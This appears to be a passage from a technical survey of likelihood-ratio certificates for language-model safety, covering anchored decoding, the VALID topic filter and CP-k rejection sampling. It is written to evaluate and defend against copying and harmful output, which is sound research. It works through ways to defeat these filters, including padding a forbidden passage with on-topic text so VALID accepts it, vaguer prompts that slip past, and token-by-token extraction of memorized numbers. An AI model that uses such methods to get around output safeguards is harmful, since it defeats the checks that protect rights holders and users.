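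A short passage's surprisal stays fixed, while the total budget grows with the length of the whole output. If the passage has w tokens with an average surprisal of s, and the output has T tokens, the certificate is vacuous once the per-token budget k reaches sw/T. At 3.2 nats per token, a 50-token passage has a surprisal of 160 nats. A budget of 0.5 nats per token totals 100 nats in a 200-token response and 500 nats in a 1,000-token one, so the certificate is vacuous only for the longer response. The passage could also begin at any of 151 positions in the 200-token response. The event bound covers all of them at once, but the reference model is more likely to produce the passage somewhere than at one given position. If all positions were equally likely, this would lower the surprisal by up to ln 151, or about 5 nats.

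Broad classes of harm are much harder to bound because their surprisal is small. If the reference model gives harmful instructions of some kind in one response in a million, S is only 13.8 nats. A budget of 0.5 nats per token reaches that total after 28 tokens, or about 20 words. A budget of 0.01 nats per token takes about 1,380 tokens to reach it, but the KL bound weakens long before then. After 500 tokens the total budget is 5 nats, which limits harmful responses to 0.015% under max-divergence and 41% under KL divergence.

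Longer outputs can also give the reference model more chances to produce the harm. If the probability is one in a million for every 100 tokens, it is about one in 100,000 over 1,000 tokens, and S falls to 11.5 nats. A budget of 0.01 nats per token then reaches S after about 1,140 tokens instead of 1,380. At 10,000 tokens S is 9.2 nats, so the per-token budget k would have to be below 0.0009 for the bound to rule anything out. That is roughly a thousandth of the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct diverges from TinyComma on ordinary prompts.

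### Surprisals of protected passages

Vijayavallabh applied the test to anchored decoding with TinyComma-1.8B as the reference model. The protected texts were 758 passages of 64 tokens from CopyBench, a benchmark of copying from novels. The median surprisal was 204.8 nats for a whole passage and 159.8 for a 50-token window, given the true text before it.

Outputs could be up to 200 tokens long, so per-token KL budgets of 0.5, 3 and 10 nats gave totals of 100, 600 and 2,000 nats. At 100 nats, the certificate still allows the median window in 63% of responses. He et al. used 3 nats per token. The resulting 600 nats exceeds the surprisal of all 758 passages, so their guarantee rules out none of the passages at 600 or 2,000 nats.

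The per-token budget at which a certificate becomes vacuous depends on both the size of the event and the length cap. The surprisals below are Vijayavallabh's, and the last column applies them to a longer cap:

| Event | Surprisal (nats) | Vacuous from k, 200 tokens | Vacuous from k, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-token window | 32.0 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| 20-token window | 63.9 | 0.32 | 0.064 |
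| 50-token window | 159.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 64-token passage | 204.8 | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| 100-token window | 319.7 | 1.60 | 0.32 |

The result also holds on BookMIA, a collection of excerpts from 100 books. A 600-nat budget was vacuous for all 4,935 passages in one half of the collection and 98.7% of the 4,935 in the other. In a first attempt, Vijayavallabh compared k with the surprisal per token and found only 32.6% of the CopyBench passages unprotected, when in fact all of them were. That comparison is valid only when the protected text is as long as the output, but these passages were about a third as long as the 200-token output.

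The surprisal also depends on the reference model and its settings. Sampling TinyComma at temperature 0.7 instead of 1.0 raised the median window's surprisal from 159.8 to 179.1 nats, because a lower temperature makes improbable tokens rarer. The median for the same kind of window was about 140 nats under Comma-7B, a larger model trained on openly licensed text. Comma-7B had not memorized the novels either, but it predicts English prose better, so a given budget protects the novels less. But a better reference model is also closer to the stronger model on ordinary text, which reduces the budget needed. From the 1.8B model to the 7B one, the ratio of the passages' surprisal rate to the log-ratio rate of ordinary text rose from 4.07 to 5.02.

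A ratio of four or five leaves room for a useful budget if the protected text is as long as the output, but not if it is a short passage in a long response. At the average of 0.857 nats per token for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and TinyComma, ordinary text accumulates 159.8 nats in about 186 tokens. At that length or longer, any budget large enough for the stronger model's average output is vacuous for the median 50-token window.

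Surprisals of exact strings also overstate the protection, since a copy with a changed comma is still a copy. Vijayavallabh tested this on 1,049 famous quotations by authors whose work is probably still in copyright, giving TinyComma the first half of each quotation as a prompt. The exact second half always had a surprisal of at least 5.69 nats, a probability of at most 0.34%. But when differences in case and punctuation did not count, TinyComma completed some short quotations in 1.6% to 14.1% of its attempts, and a 14.1% probability is a surprisal of only about 2 nats.

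### Where copying began

To see whether the threshold matters in practice, Vijayavallabh ran anchored decoding on nine pairs of models, raising the budget until copying appeared. Vijayavallabh had fine-tuned the stronger model in each pair to memorize protected passages. The system had to continue a passage from its first 20 tokens. Copying was measured as the share of the passage's words that appeared in near-verbatim runs of at least 20 words, and it was considered to begin at the budget where this share averaged 1%. The reference models alone scored zero.

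Copying began when k was between 0.88 and 1.17 times the passages' surprisal per token. For TinyComma and a memorizing version of Llama 8B, for example, surprisal was 3.24 nats per token and copying began at k = 2.87.

Some of these ratios are below 1 because the longest passage set the length cap, which made the total budget larger than kT for a typical passage. For the median passage, the certificate became vacuous once the per-token budget k reached 0.84 to 0.89 times the surprisal rate. In eight of the nine pairs, this threshold was below the point where copying began, and in the ninth the two almost coincided. For 50-token windows, the certificate became vacuous at only 0.08 to 0.17 times the rate.

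An operator cannot rely on the exact ratio. Changing only how long the stronger model trained on the passages moved one pair's ratio from 0.88 to 1.35, and serving the memorizing Llama model through its chat template raised its ratio from 0.89 to 1.22. Two attempts to predict the starting point more precisely failed. The form of attack also affects how much text is recovered. With a budget of 3 nats per token, a single query recovered 1.2% of a passage on average, but an attacker who supplied the true text before each window recovered 9.7%.

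### Vacuous certificates without copying

A vacuous certificate does not show that a system leaks. The threshold theorem considers every distribution that fits the budget, including one that recites the passage every time, but a real decoder produces only one of these distributions. Anchored decoding also releases its budget gradually, so it may be unable to use all of it on one short passage.

The quotation experiment illustrates the difference. The stronger model was Llama-3.1-70B, and the system generated up to 64 tokens after the first half of each quotation:

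| Budget per token | Total budget (nats) | Quotations with a vacuous certificate | Responses that reproduced the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 44.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 64 | 78.9% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 192 | 99.9% | 9.74% |
| 10 | 640 | 100% | 69.82% |

Without a budget, the 70B model reproduced the second half of the quotation in 76.39% of responses. With a budget of 0.5 nats per token, no quotations leaked, even though the certificate ruled out nothing for almost half of them. At other budgets, every protected quotation that leaked was one for which the certificate ruled out nothing.

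Systems with the same vacuous certificate can also differ widely in how much text an attacker recovers. Vijayavallabh replaced the KL charge with a Rényi charge of order 8 while keeping the budget at 3 nats per token. Both versions had a total budget of 600 nats, and their certificates were vacuous for all 758 passages. Against the attacker who supplied the true preceding text, average recovery fell from 9.7% with the KL charge to 0.1% with the Rényi charge. The Rényi version achieved this by restricting 99.6% of steps on ordinary prompts, compared with 0.4% for the KL version.

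These tests are useful evidence, but they cover only the works, prompts and attacks that somebody tried. The certificate was originally attractive because it would also cover untested ones.

Another possible reply is that the budget greatly overstates how far the system departs from the reference model. At 3 nats per token, anchored decoding may use up to 600 nats on a 200-token response, but it used an average of 165.0 on ordinary prompts. At 20 nats per token, the limit rises to 4,000 nats, but the average was only 171.3. None of the more than 100,000 outputs exceeded its budget, so the accounting works as intended.

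The permitted budget holds for every prompt, including one written by an attacker, while the spent budget describes only the prompts in the test. The spent budget is also an average over responses, so it can hide a rare recitation. Even if an operator used it in place of K, its 165.0 nats would still exceed the median window's 159.8. At 0.5 nats per token, the average spent budget is 78.5 nats, which would tighten the KL bound on the window only from 63% to about 50%, and only on average over those prompts.

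The spent budget is more useful for finding slack. Lowering the per-token budget from 20 to 3 nats removes 3,400 nats from the permitted total but changes the average spend by only 6 nats, so ordinary responses barely change. For the certificate to rule anything out for the median window, the operator has to set the budget below 0.8 nats per token. A budget that low also alters ordinary responses, because it is less than the stronger model's average divergence.

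### Weak bounds in fine-tuned models

Large budgets also occur outside anchored decoding. In *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) studied models fine-tuned on small private datasets, where memorization is especially likely. They trained two models on separate halves of each dataset and applied the smaller-probability rule of Vyas and colleagues at each token.

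On a dataset of mathematics abstracts, the 99th percentile of the resulting max-divergence budget was 11.6 nats for a single token, which allows a token to be about 110,000 times as likely as under the reference model. A token chosen uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 has a surprisal of only 10.4 nats, so in these contexts the certificate could not exclude even a token that the reference model had picked at random.

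Segal and colleagues trace the problem to spikes in probability. In their example, one model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.1, while the other has memorized an answer and gives one token 0.91 and the rest 0.01 each. The overlap is 0.19, so the budget is 1.66 nats. The combined model gives the memorized token a probability of 0.53, the maximum under this budget.

The weakness also appeared in practice in another experiment, where the training data paired invented names with ten-digit identification numbers and an attacker tried to extract each number one token at a time. The attacker recovered 73% of the complete numbers from an unprotected model, 15% under the smaller-probability rule and 34% under a variant based on KL divergence. The models had trained for 50 epochs to encourage memorization, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

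Segal and colleagues' own method measures each token's probability relative to the geometric mean over the vocabulary, and replaces most of the changes from fine-tuning with the original model's values. The 99th percentile of its budget was 0.004, and the attacker recovered fewer than 0.1% of the numbers. But an operator cannot compare 0.004 directly with S, because it limits a ratio of relative probabilities. Converting it into a limit on the actual probability ratio requires another factor, which depends on the geometric means of the two distributions and can differ between prompts.

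## Accepting or rejecting whole responses

The simplest way to enforce a likelihood-ratio bound is to let the stronger model finish its response and then decide whether to release it. VALID, the topic filter by Emde and colleagues, does this using a small model trained on the permitted subject as its reference model.

### The procedure and its certificate

Write m for the stronger model and p for the reference model. Given a prompt x, VALID takes these steps:

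1. Draw a response y from the stronger model and count its tokens, T.
2. Compute the log-ratio ln[m(y | x) / p(y)]. The reference model scores the response without seeing the prompt.
3. If the log-ratio is at most kT, return the response.
4. Otherwise draw again. After N rejected draws, return a message that the system abstains.

For every prompt x and every response y of T tokens, the served distribution q then satisfies

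q(y | x) ≤ N · e^(kT) · p(y).

The proof starts with a single draw, on which VALID returns y only if the stronger model produces y and y passes the test. If y fails the test, the probability of returning it is 0. If y passes, rearranging the test gives m(y | x) ≤ e^(kT) · p(y), so the probability of returning y is at most e^(kT) · p(y). Adding up the probabilities for at most N draws gives the bound. The right-hand side does not contain x, so the bound holds for every prompt, including an attacker's.

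Emde and colleagues write the bound as 2^(kT) · N · p(y), so their logarithms are base 2 and their k is in bits per token. The formula above is the same bound with k in nats per token. The difference matters because most software returns natural logarithms. In the medical experiment described below, the threshold that best separated on-topic from off-topic answers was 5.35 bits per token, or 3.71 nats. An operator who compared natural log-ratios with 5.35 but reported a bound of 2^(kT) would understate the bound on a 100-token response by a factor of e^164.

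The exact served probability is also easy to write down. If φ is the probability that VALID rejects a draw for a given prompt, then a response that passes the test has

q(y | x) = m(y | x) · (1 + φ + … + φ^(N−1)) = m(y | x) · (1 − φ^N) / (1 − φ),

and the system abstains with probability φ^N. The factor after m(y | x) is also the expected number of draws. With φ = 0.2 and N = 5, it is 1.25, and the system abstains on about one request in 3,000. The certificate uses the larger factor of 5 because φ depends on the prompt, and an attacker may find one for which nearly every draw fails.

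An attacker who wants one exact response has to find a prompt that makes it improbable enough to pass VALID's test. Emde and colleagues use the sentence "The cow drinks milk" as an example. Asking the stronger model to repeat the sentence makes that output almost certain, which raises the log-ratio and makes VALID more likely to reject it. A vaguer question, such as which animal drinks milk, makes the sentence less probable and may get it through.

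### A fixed threshold or a growing one

VALID could instead compare the log-ratio with a fixed threshold. In the example from Emde and colleagues, the log-ratio grows by 0.69 nats per on-topic token (reference probability 0.05) and 2.30 nats per off-topic token (reference probability 0.01). A threshold of 10 nats would reject every on-topic answer of 15 tokens or more and accept off-topic answers of up to four tokens. Raising the threshold would admit longer answers of both kinds.

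In the example, a threshold of kT separates on-topic from off-topic answers at every length if k is between 0.69 and 2.30. With k = 2, VALID accepts all the on-topic answers and rejects all the off-topic ones, but the budget grows with length. Before adding ln N for the retries, it is 20 nats for a 10-token response, 200 for 100 tokens and 2,000 for 1,000 tokens. A fixed threshold of 10 nats would have kept the budget at 10 + ln N, but VALID would then have rejected nearly all long responses.

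If a response has a surprisal of s nats per token, its bound is N · e^((k−s)T), which still tightens with length as long as k is less than s. The off-topic answers in the example have s = 4.61, so with k = 2 and one draw the bound is 0.074^T, or about 10^−113 at 100 tokens.

### Three experiments

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on three subjects. They trained each reference model from scratch, using the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model:

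| Subject | Stronger model | Reference model | Off-topic text | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 33.7M parameters | Film reviews, the Bible and other text | 128 tokens |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned | 109.3M parameters | Other newsgroup topics and the texts above | 128 tokens |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184M parameters | Answers to general-knowledge questions | Mostly 15–38 tokens |

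For the first two subjects, the prompt was the first half of a 256-token passage and the response was the second half. The medical reference model was trained on about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a collection based on biomedical research papers, and then on answers generated by Llama. Training took about two hours on eight H100 processors.

The team first scored existing texts instead of generating new ones. They chose k so that VALID would reject 10% of on-topic responses, then computed the bound for each off-topic response. In all three experiments, 95% of the off-topic responses had a bound below 10^−10. In the medical experiment, with a looser threshold of 5.35 bits per token, VALID rejected 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of on-topic ones.

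An operator would more likely start from a required certificate and ask how many on-topic answers the system must reject to meet it. Emde and colleagues therefore set a limit ε and chose k so that the bound was at most ε for every off-topic response in the test set. With one draw per medical question, a limit of 10^−5 led VALID to reject 15% of the on-topic answers.

They also measured how much the filter lowered Llama's score on the 1,000 questions of the PubMedQA benchmark, each of which has a short answer of yes, no or maybe and a longer written answer. A question counted as correct if Llama chose the right short answer and VALID accepted the benchmark's written answer. Without a filter, Llama scored 73.4%. The score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 10^−5 and to 47.7% with a limit of 10^−10. The whole decline came from rejected written answers, because the filter could not change which short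 answer Llama chose.

The results were much worse on medical and biological questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. The score was 14.1% with a limit of 10^−10, and 37.1% even with a vacuous limit of 1. Emde and colleagues found that the reference model gave many of these answers probabilities closer to those of off-topic text. They think training it on questions in the style of MMLU would help. An operator should therefore expect false rejections when users want a style of answer that the reference model has not seen, even if the questions are on topic.

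To see how much the filter added, the team divided the stronger model's probability of each off-topic response, given its ordinary prompt, by VALID's bound. At 10% false rejection, the median ratio was about 10^24 for the existing medical texts. For off-topic answers that Llama generated itself, the median was 10^33, but the 10th percentile was only 10^−8. For at least a tenth of those answers, the bound was therefore at least 100 million times larger than the probability Llama already gave them, so it added no guarantee for the ordinary prompt, although it could still limit their probability under an attacker's prompt.

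The median ratio on the generated answers was 10^24 for a reference model with 27.5 million parameters and 10^35 for one with 60.3 million. A model with 184 million parameters did no better on this measure than the 60.3-million-parameter model, possibly because it overfitted the limited training data.

VALID can keep a model on its subject, but a good score does not mean that its answer is correct. Emde and colleagues warn that the reference model may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings. The reference model also does not receive the question, so it assigns "Once a year" the same probability whether the question is about tax returns, where that is a sensible answer, or about how often to shower, where it is a poor one.

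### Long strings are always improbable

All of these bounds apply to one exact string at a time, and any long string is improbable. In the example with k = 2, the bound on any single on-topic answer of T tokens is 0.37^T, which falls below 10^−10 at 24 tokens. The bound is this small only because there are so many possible answers, and the system still gives an on-topic answer to every on-topic question.

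The certificate also covers prompts that ask for the string directly. Without a filter, a request to repeat a sentence could raise that sentence's probability almost to 1. But a bound of 10^−10 requires the reference model's surprisal to exceed the threshold by only 0.18 nats per token for a 128-token response, compared with 0.92 for a 25-token response.

In the medical results, the off-topic answers were usually shorter than the on-topic ones, which made them more probable under the reference model and loosened their bounds. When Emde and colleagues resampled the two sets to have the same distribution of lengths, the bounds separated on-topic from off-topic answers much better.

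The shortest off-topic responses also tend to determine how strict the threshold must be. With one draw, a bound of ε on a response with surprisal S requires

k ≤ (S − ln(1/ε)) / T.

Suppose that off-topic text has a surprisal of 4.61 nats per token and ε is 10^−10. Then k can be at most 3.07 for a 15-token response and 4.37 for a 100-token response. An operator who removed short responses from the test set could therefore loosen the filter and still report the same certificate. Emde and colleagues excluded answers of fewer than 10 tokens when applying the method to medical questions, because short answers are often ambiguous. For instance, "10 million people every year" could answer a question about geography or about a disease.

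### Adding up the bounds

An operator usually cares about the total probability of forbidden responses. Emde and colleagues describe a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one response from a forbidden test set per year. They recommend limiting each response's probability to about 10^−9 per request. At about 315 million requests a year, this limit allows each response in the test set to appear about 0.315 times a year on average. If the test set contains 1,000 responses, the bounds add up to about 315 appearances a year. That total excludes responses outside the test set.

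For a whole set E of forbidden responses with at most T_max tokens, adding up the certificate gives

q(E | x) ≤ N · e^(k·T_max) · p(E).

Emde and colleagues do not use this sum because they cannot list or precisely describe the forbidden set. The formula needs only the reference model's total probability for the set, so listing every response is not strictly necessary. The greater difficulty is that e^(k·T_max) grows with length while p(E) may not shrink.

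Suppose that a forbidden passage has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.01 under the reference model. Let E contain every response of T tokens that begins with this passage. The rest of the response can be anything, so p(E) is 10^−20 at every length. A single response in E becomes less probable with each additional token. If the text after the passage is on-topic, with a probability of 0.05 per token, the bounds for k = 2 and N = 1 are:

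| Tokens in the response | Bound on one response | Bound on the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 × 10^−12 | 5 × 10^−12 |
| 15 | 3 × 10^−14 | 1 × 10^−7 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^−16 | 0.002 |
| 25 | 2 × 10^−18 | 1 (vacuous) |
| 30 | 1 × 10^−20 | 1 (vacuous) |

The bound on one response tightens by nine orders of magnitude while the bound on the set becomes useless.

VALID can return the forbidden passage every time, so the weakness is in practice as well as in the proof. Suppose an attacker's prompt makes the stronger model write the ten forbidden tokens with certainty. They add 46.1 nats to the log-ratio, and the test allows only 20 nats for ten tokens, so VALID would reject the passage on its own. Now suppose the attacker also asks for 20 tokens of ordinary on-topic text. At each position, the stronger model gives each of ten tokens a probability of 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.05.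 This text adds 13.9 nats, for a total of 59.9, and the test allows 60. VALID therefore accepts every such response, and they all contain the passage, even though each complete response has a probability of only 10^−20, which is within its certificate.

The padding works because a length-normalized threshold limits the average log-ratio per token. Each on-topic token raises the limit on the total log-ratio by 2 nats but adds only 0.69 nats to the total. Emde and colleagues consider a similar attack, in which a prompt asks the stronger model to repeat a string to which the reference model assigns high probability and then answer a forbidden question. They expect this to be difficult because the attacker cannot see the reference model's probabilities and the reference model has never learned the forbidden information. In the example above, however, the attacker can use ordinary text on the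 permitted subject instead of a special string, as long as there is enough of it.

### Variants of the same text

Paraphrases have the same effect as padding because they divide the probability of a forbidden idea among many strings. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10^12 texts differ from a 50-token passage in at most two tokens. Most of these texts are nonsense with almost no probability, but a few can add substantially to the total. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B produced the exact continuation with a probability of 0.143. Including two close variants raised the total to 0.358. For some other passages, near-copies had a total probability of more than 0.85 even though the exact text had a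 probability of zero.

These figures come from models that had memorized the text, so the gap may differ for a reference model that never saw it. They still show that the probability of one string can be a poor estimate of the probability of copying.

Measuring the total takes a lot of computation. Cooper and colleagues calculate that an event with a probability of 0.01 takes about 300 samples to detect with 95% confidence, and that a reliable estimate of a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000. Their own method searches for the most probable continuations and adds up the probabilities of those that are close enough to the original. It takes about as much computation as 20 samples, but it gives only a lower bound. A certificate needs an upper bound on p(E), so the method can show that a single-string figure is too optimistic but can't provide the correct figure.

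Sampling the reference model can give an upper bound on the probability that it produces a given event. Vijayavallabh uses the rule that if an event never occurs in M independent draws, its probability is at most 3/M with 95% confidence. VALID's reference model ignores the prompt, so one test would cover all prompts. But the bound on the event's probability under the served distribution is N · e^(k·T_max) times larger. For the 30-token responses above, the operator would need more than 3 × e^60 draws, or about 3 × 10^26, to bring that bound below 1.

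Another option is to sample the deployed model directly, as in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*. This avoids the exponential factor, but samples for one prompt provide little evidence about others. Harmful outputs are also so rare in well-trained models that ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero on their probability. The method therefore steers generation toward harmful outputs to get a higher lower bound that is still rigorous.

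### Retrying until something passes

VALID stops after N draws. CP-k, an earlier algorithm by Vyas and colleagues that inspired VALID, keeps drawing until an output passes. The k in its name is a threshold for the whole output, not for each token, and is written here as c nats. CP-k accepts an output if its log-ratio to every safe model is at most c. Unlike VALID's reference model, these safe models take the prompt as input.

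Let ν be the probability that CP-k accepts a draw. As with VALID, the probability of producing and accepting a particular output y on any one draw is at most e^c · p(y | x). The algorithm reaches draw i only if the first i − 1 draws have failed, which has a probability of (1 − ν)^(i−1). Therefore

q(y | x) ≤ e^c · p(y | x) · [1 + (1 − ν) + (1 − ν)² + …] = e^c · p(y | x) / ν.

Retrying after rejections raises the budget from c, the threshold on the log-ratio, to c + ln(1/ν), where ν is the acceptance rate. Vyas and colleagues measure the budget in bits, so each halving of the acceptance rate adds one bit. They suggest setting the threshold at the median log-ratio of the stronger model's outputs, so that half the draws pass and retrying adds only one bit.

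CP-k has a sharp cutoff, so an output just below the threshold always passes and one just above it never does. A smoother version accepts each output with probability min(1, e^c · p(y | x) / m(y | x)). Multiplying by m(y | x), the probability of drawing y, gives min(m(y | x), e^c · p(y | x)). The algorithm has in effect clipped the stronger model's probability at e^c times the reference model's. The sum of the clipped probabilities, Z, is the acceptance rate, and retrying divides each of them by Z:

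q(y | x) = min(m(y | x), e^c · p(y | x)) / Z ≤ (e^c / Z) · p(y | x).

Prinster and colleagues define their policy by the same formula, with β in place of e^c. They point out that nobody can compute Z when the number of possible outputs is huge, and that rejection sampling lets an operator draw outputs without it. The operator still needs Z to state the likelihood-ratio bound, because the largest ratio in the served distribution can be β/Z, which is greater than β whenever the system rejects anything. Prinster and colleagues' own guarantee concerns measured risk, and their method of calibrating β accounts for the renormalization.

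A small example with a cap of β = 2 shows the difference between abstaining and retrying:

| Output | Reference model | Stronger model | Clip and abstain | Clip and retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Abstention | – | – | 0.38 | – |

If the system abstains after a rejection, output C is twice as likely as under the reference model. If it retries, the 0.38 probability of rejection is divided among the three outputs in proportion to their clipped probabilities, which makes output C 2/0.62, or about 3.2, times as likely as under the reference model. Abstaining keeps the bound at β because the rejected probability goes to a fixed message that the operator knows is harmless.

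Retrying adds little to the bound when rejections are rare. In an experiment with images, Vyas and colleagues planted many copies of two pictures in a training set and applied CP-k with a threshold of 500 bits. The acceptance rate was 96.5%, so retrying added only 0.05 bits. None of 2,000 sampled images copied the planted pictures. The budget of about 500 bits is large, but they estimate that a typical image in the collection has a surprisal of about 7,680 bits, so the bound on reproducing one may still be meaningful. They note that the bound applies only to exact reproduction. It is therefore also a single-string bound, and does not by itself limit the probability of copies with a few altered pixels.

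The acceptance rate also depends on the prompt. If an attacker finds a prompt for which only one draw in a million passes, a system that retries without limit adds 13.8 nats to its budget for that prompt. If no output can pass, CP-k never stops. An operator who wants one budget for all prompts therefore needs a cap on the number of draws, as in VALID, or a proven minimum for the acceptance rate.

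A modest cap on the number of draws is usually worth the slightly looser bound. On the medical questions, allowing five draws instead of one roughly halved false rejections for thresholds above 2 bits per token, and added at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats, to the budget. Ten draws would add at most 2.3 nats, a factor of ten in the bound. The benefit disappears at temperatures near zero because the stronger model writes almost the same response every time.

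However, unlimited retries make the budget grow with output length again, even if the threshold is fixed. Vyas and colleagues show that with c = 0 and a single reference model, the smoother version's acceptance rate equals the overlap of the two models. For the two-symbol models in the toy example, retrying until acceptance therefore gives budgets of 0.3 nats at 10 symbols, 1.2 at 100 and 6.9 at 1,000. Abstaining after one draw keeps the budget at zero, but at 1,000 symbols the system answers only about one request in a thousand.

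## Estimating refusals and compute as responses lengthen

A fixed threshold on the log-ratio keeps the budget from growing with length, but fewer long drafts pass it, so the operator faces more refusals, more computation or both. To forecast either increase at a given length, the operator needs the acceptance rate ν, the probability that a single draft of that length passes.

### Acceptance, draws and tokens

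If a system makes at most N independent draws, it abstains with probability (1 − ν)^N and makes (1 − (1 − ν)^N)/ν draws on average. Without a limit, the average is 1/ν. When ν is small, N must be at least about ln(1/δ)/ν to keep the probability of abstention below δ.

Suppose that q writes the drafts in the two-symbol example and the threshold is zero. CP-k then accepts a draft only if it is at least as probable under the reference model as under q, which means at most 55 As in 100 symbols or 550 in 1,000. The smoother version also accepts some drafts above the threshold, and its acceptance rate equals the overlap. The last three columns refer to the smoother version:

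| Symbols | CP-k accepts | Smoother version accepts | Average draws | Symbols generated per answer | Draws for 1% abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 74% | 1.3 | 13 | 4 |
| 100 | 18% | 31% | 3.2 | 320 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.074% | 0.14% | 700 | 700,000 | 3,200 |

As response length grows from 10 to 1,000 symbols, the number of draws rises about 500-fold, but the number of generated symbols rises about 50,000-fold because each draft is also 100 times longer. The reference model also has to score every draft, although it can process all the tokens of a finished draft in parallel.

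Bad drafts are hard to abandon early because a log-ratio that is high halfway through can fall again with later tokens. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) saves draws by ruling out prefixes that have already failed, but it does so under hard constraints, where a failed prefix cannot recover.

Raising the fixed threshold postpones the decline. With a threshold of 10 nats, CP-k accepts nearly every draft of 100 symbols, 48% at 500, 5.7% at 1,000 and 0.04% at 2,000. For a threshold of c nats, both versions accept a draft with probability at most e^((c − R_T)/2). Averaging this over independent tokens from q gives

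ν ≤ e^(c/2) · B^T, where B = Σ_v √(p(v) · q(v)).

The threshold changes only the constant factor in the bound. In the two-symbol example, B is 0.9949, so the bound halves every 137 symbols at any threshold. Raising the threshold by one nat multiplies the bound by 1.65, and about 100 more symbols offset that increase.

If the threshold is instead k nats per token, acceptance changes with the length of independent-token drafts in one of two ways. It approaches 1 if k is above the average log-ratio per token, and falls exponentially if k is below it. In the example, a threshold of twice the average rejects almost no drafts at 1,000 symbols, but the budget is then 40 nats.

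Low acceptance also changes the accepted answers. Vyas and colleagues prove that when CP-k retries until it accepts, the total variation distance between the served distribution and the stronger model's is at most 1 − ν. When ν is near zero, this bound doesn't guarantee that users get output similar to the stronger model's.

### Forecasts for real models

An operator can estimate the acceptance rate ν by having the stronger model write a few hundred drafts, scoring them with the reference model, and recording the running log-ratio R_T at several lengths. The share of drafts with R_T ≤ c estimates CP-k's acceptance rate, and the average of min(1, e^(c − R_T)) estimates the smoother version's. The operator can reuse the same drafts for every threshold. For lengths at which almost no drafts pass, the operator can plot ln ν against T at shorter lengths and extend the line.

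Extending the line makes sense only if the models disagree about as much late in a response as early in it. Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, measured this on long solutions to 500 math problems, using a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters and a related one with 1.5 billion. The overlap of their next-token distributions averaged about 0.92 and did not fall over the first 12,000 tokens. It was 0.010 higher in the second half of a solution than in the first.

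Meng was studying speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and a large one accepts or replaces them. An overlap of 0.92 works well for this because replacing one bad token takes little compute. A test of the whole response is much stricter. If the tokens were independent and each had an overlap of 0.92, the overlap of a 1,000-token response would be at most 4% and could be as low as 6 × 10^−37. It can be near 4% when the models give the same tokens different probabilities, and near the minimum when each model uses tokens that the other never would. Average token overlap is therefore a poor substitute for measuring R_T.

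Disagreement was also greater at words such as "wait" and "however", which often mark a change of approach in the reasoning. The overlap there was only 0.79, and it was 0.44 when the small model came from a different family.

Acceptance rates also vary between prompts, and using their average underestimates refusals. Suppose that half of all prompts have an acceptance rate of 90% and the other half 0.1%. A system with ten draws would abstain on almost half of requests, but the average acceptance rate of 45% would predict only 0.25%. An operator should compute (1 − ν)^N for each prompt, where ν is its acceptance rate and N is the number of draws, and average the results.

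A fixed threshold also favors short responses. Suppose both models in the two-symbol example make half their responses 10 symbols long and the other half 1,000. With a threshold of zero, only 0.2% of accepted responses are long. The system still has to generate the long drafts, so it produces about 1,350 symbols for each accepted response, which is nearly always 10 symbols long.

### Exact, approximate and capped sampling

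The calculations so far assume that the served distribution is a clipped or filtered version of the model that generates the drafts. The compute required is very different if the reference model generates the drafts and the operator wants the stronger model's exact distribution.

Let g be the distribution the operator wants and h the distribution that generates the drafts. Rejection sampling accepts a draft y with probability g(y)/(M · h(y)), where M is the largest value of g(y)/h(y). Each draft is accepted with probability 1/M, so the expected number of draws is M, which equals e raised to the max-divergence of g from h. Sampling exactly from q with drafts from the fair-coin model takes 1.2^T draws on average for a response of T symbols, which is about 6 draws at 10 symbols, 83 million at 100 and 10^79 at 1,000.

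A cleverer rule for accepting drafts would not help. Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, prove that M is the minimum for any exact sampler that decides when to stop from the drafts it has seen so far. Let D be the number of the accepted draft. For any event E,

g(E) = Σ_i Pr(D = i and draft i is in E) ≤ Σ_i Pr(D ≥ i) · h(E) = h(E) · E[D].

The inequality holds because a sampler must reach draft i to accept it, and whether it reaches draft i depends only on earlier drafts. The expected number of draws is therefore at least the largest value of g(E)/h(E) over all events E.

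The clipped distribution obeys the same rule. It is at most 1/ν times as likely as the stronger model to produce any output, so sampling from it using the stronger model's drafts takes 1/ν drafts. Prinster and colleagues point out that the safe policy can write the drafts instead. The acceptance rate is then ν/β, where β is their cap, so this takes fewer drafts whenever β is below 1.

Approximate sampling can greatly reduce the compute needed. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, require only that the output distribution be within total variation distance ε of the target. Their sampler makes a fixed number of draws and ignores any whose likelihood ratio exceeds a chosen level. If it accepts none, it returns one of the draws at random.

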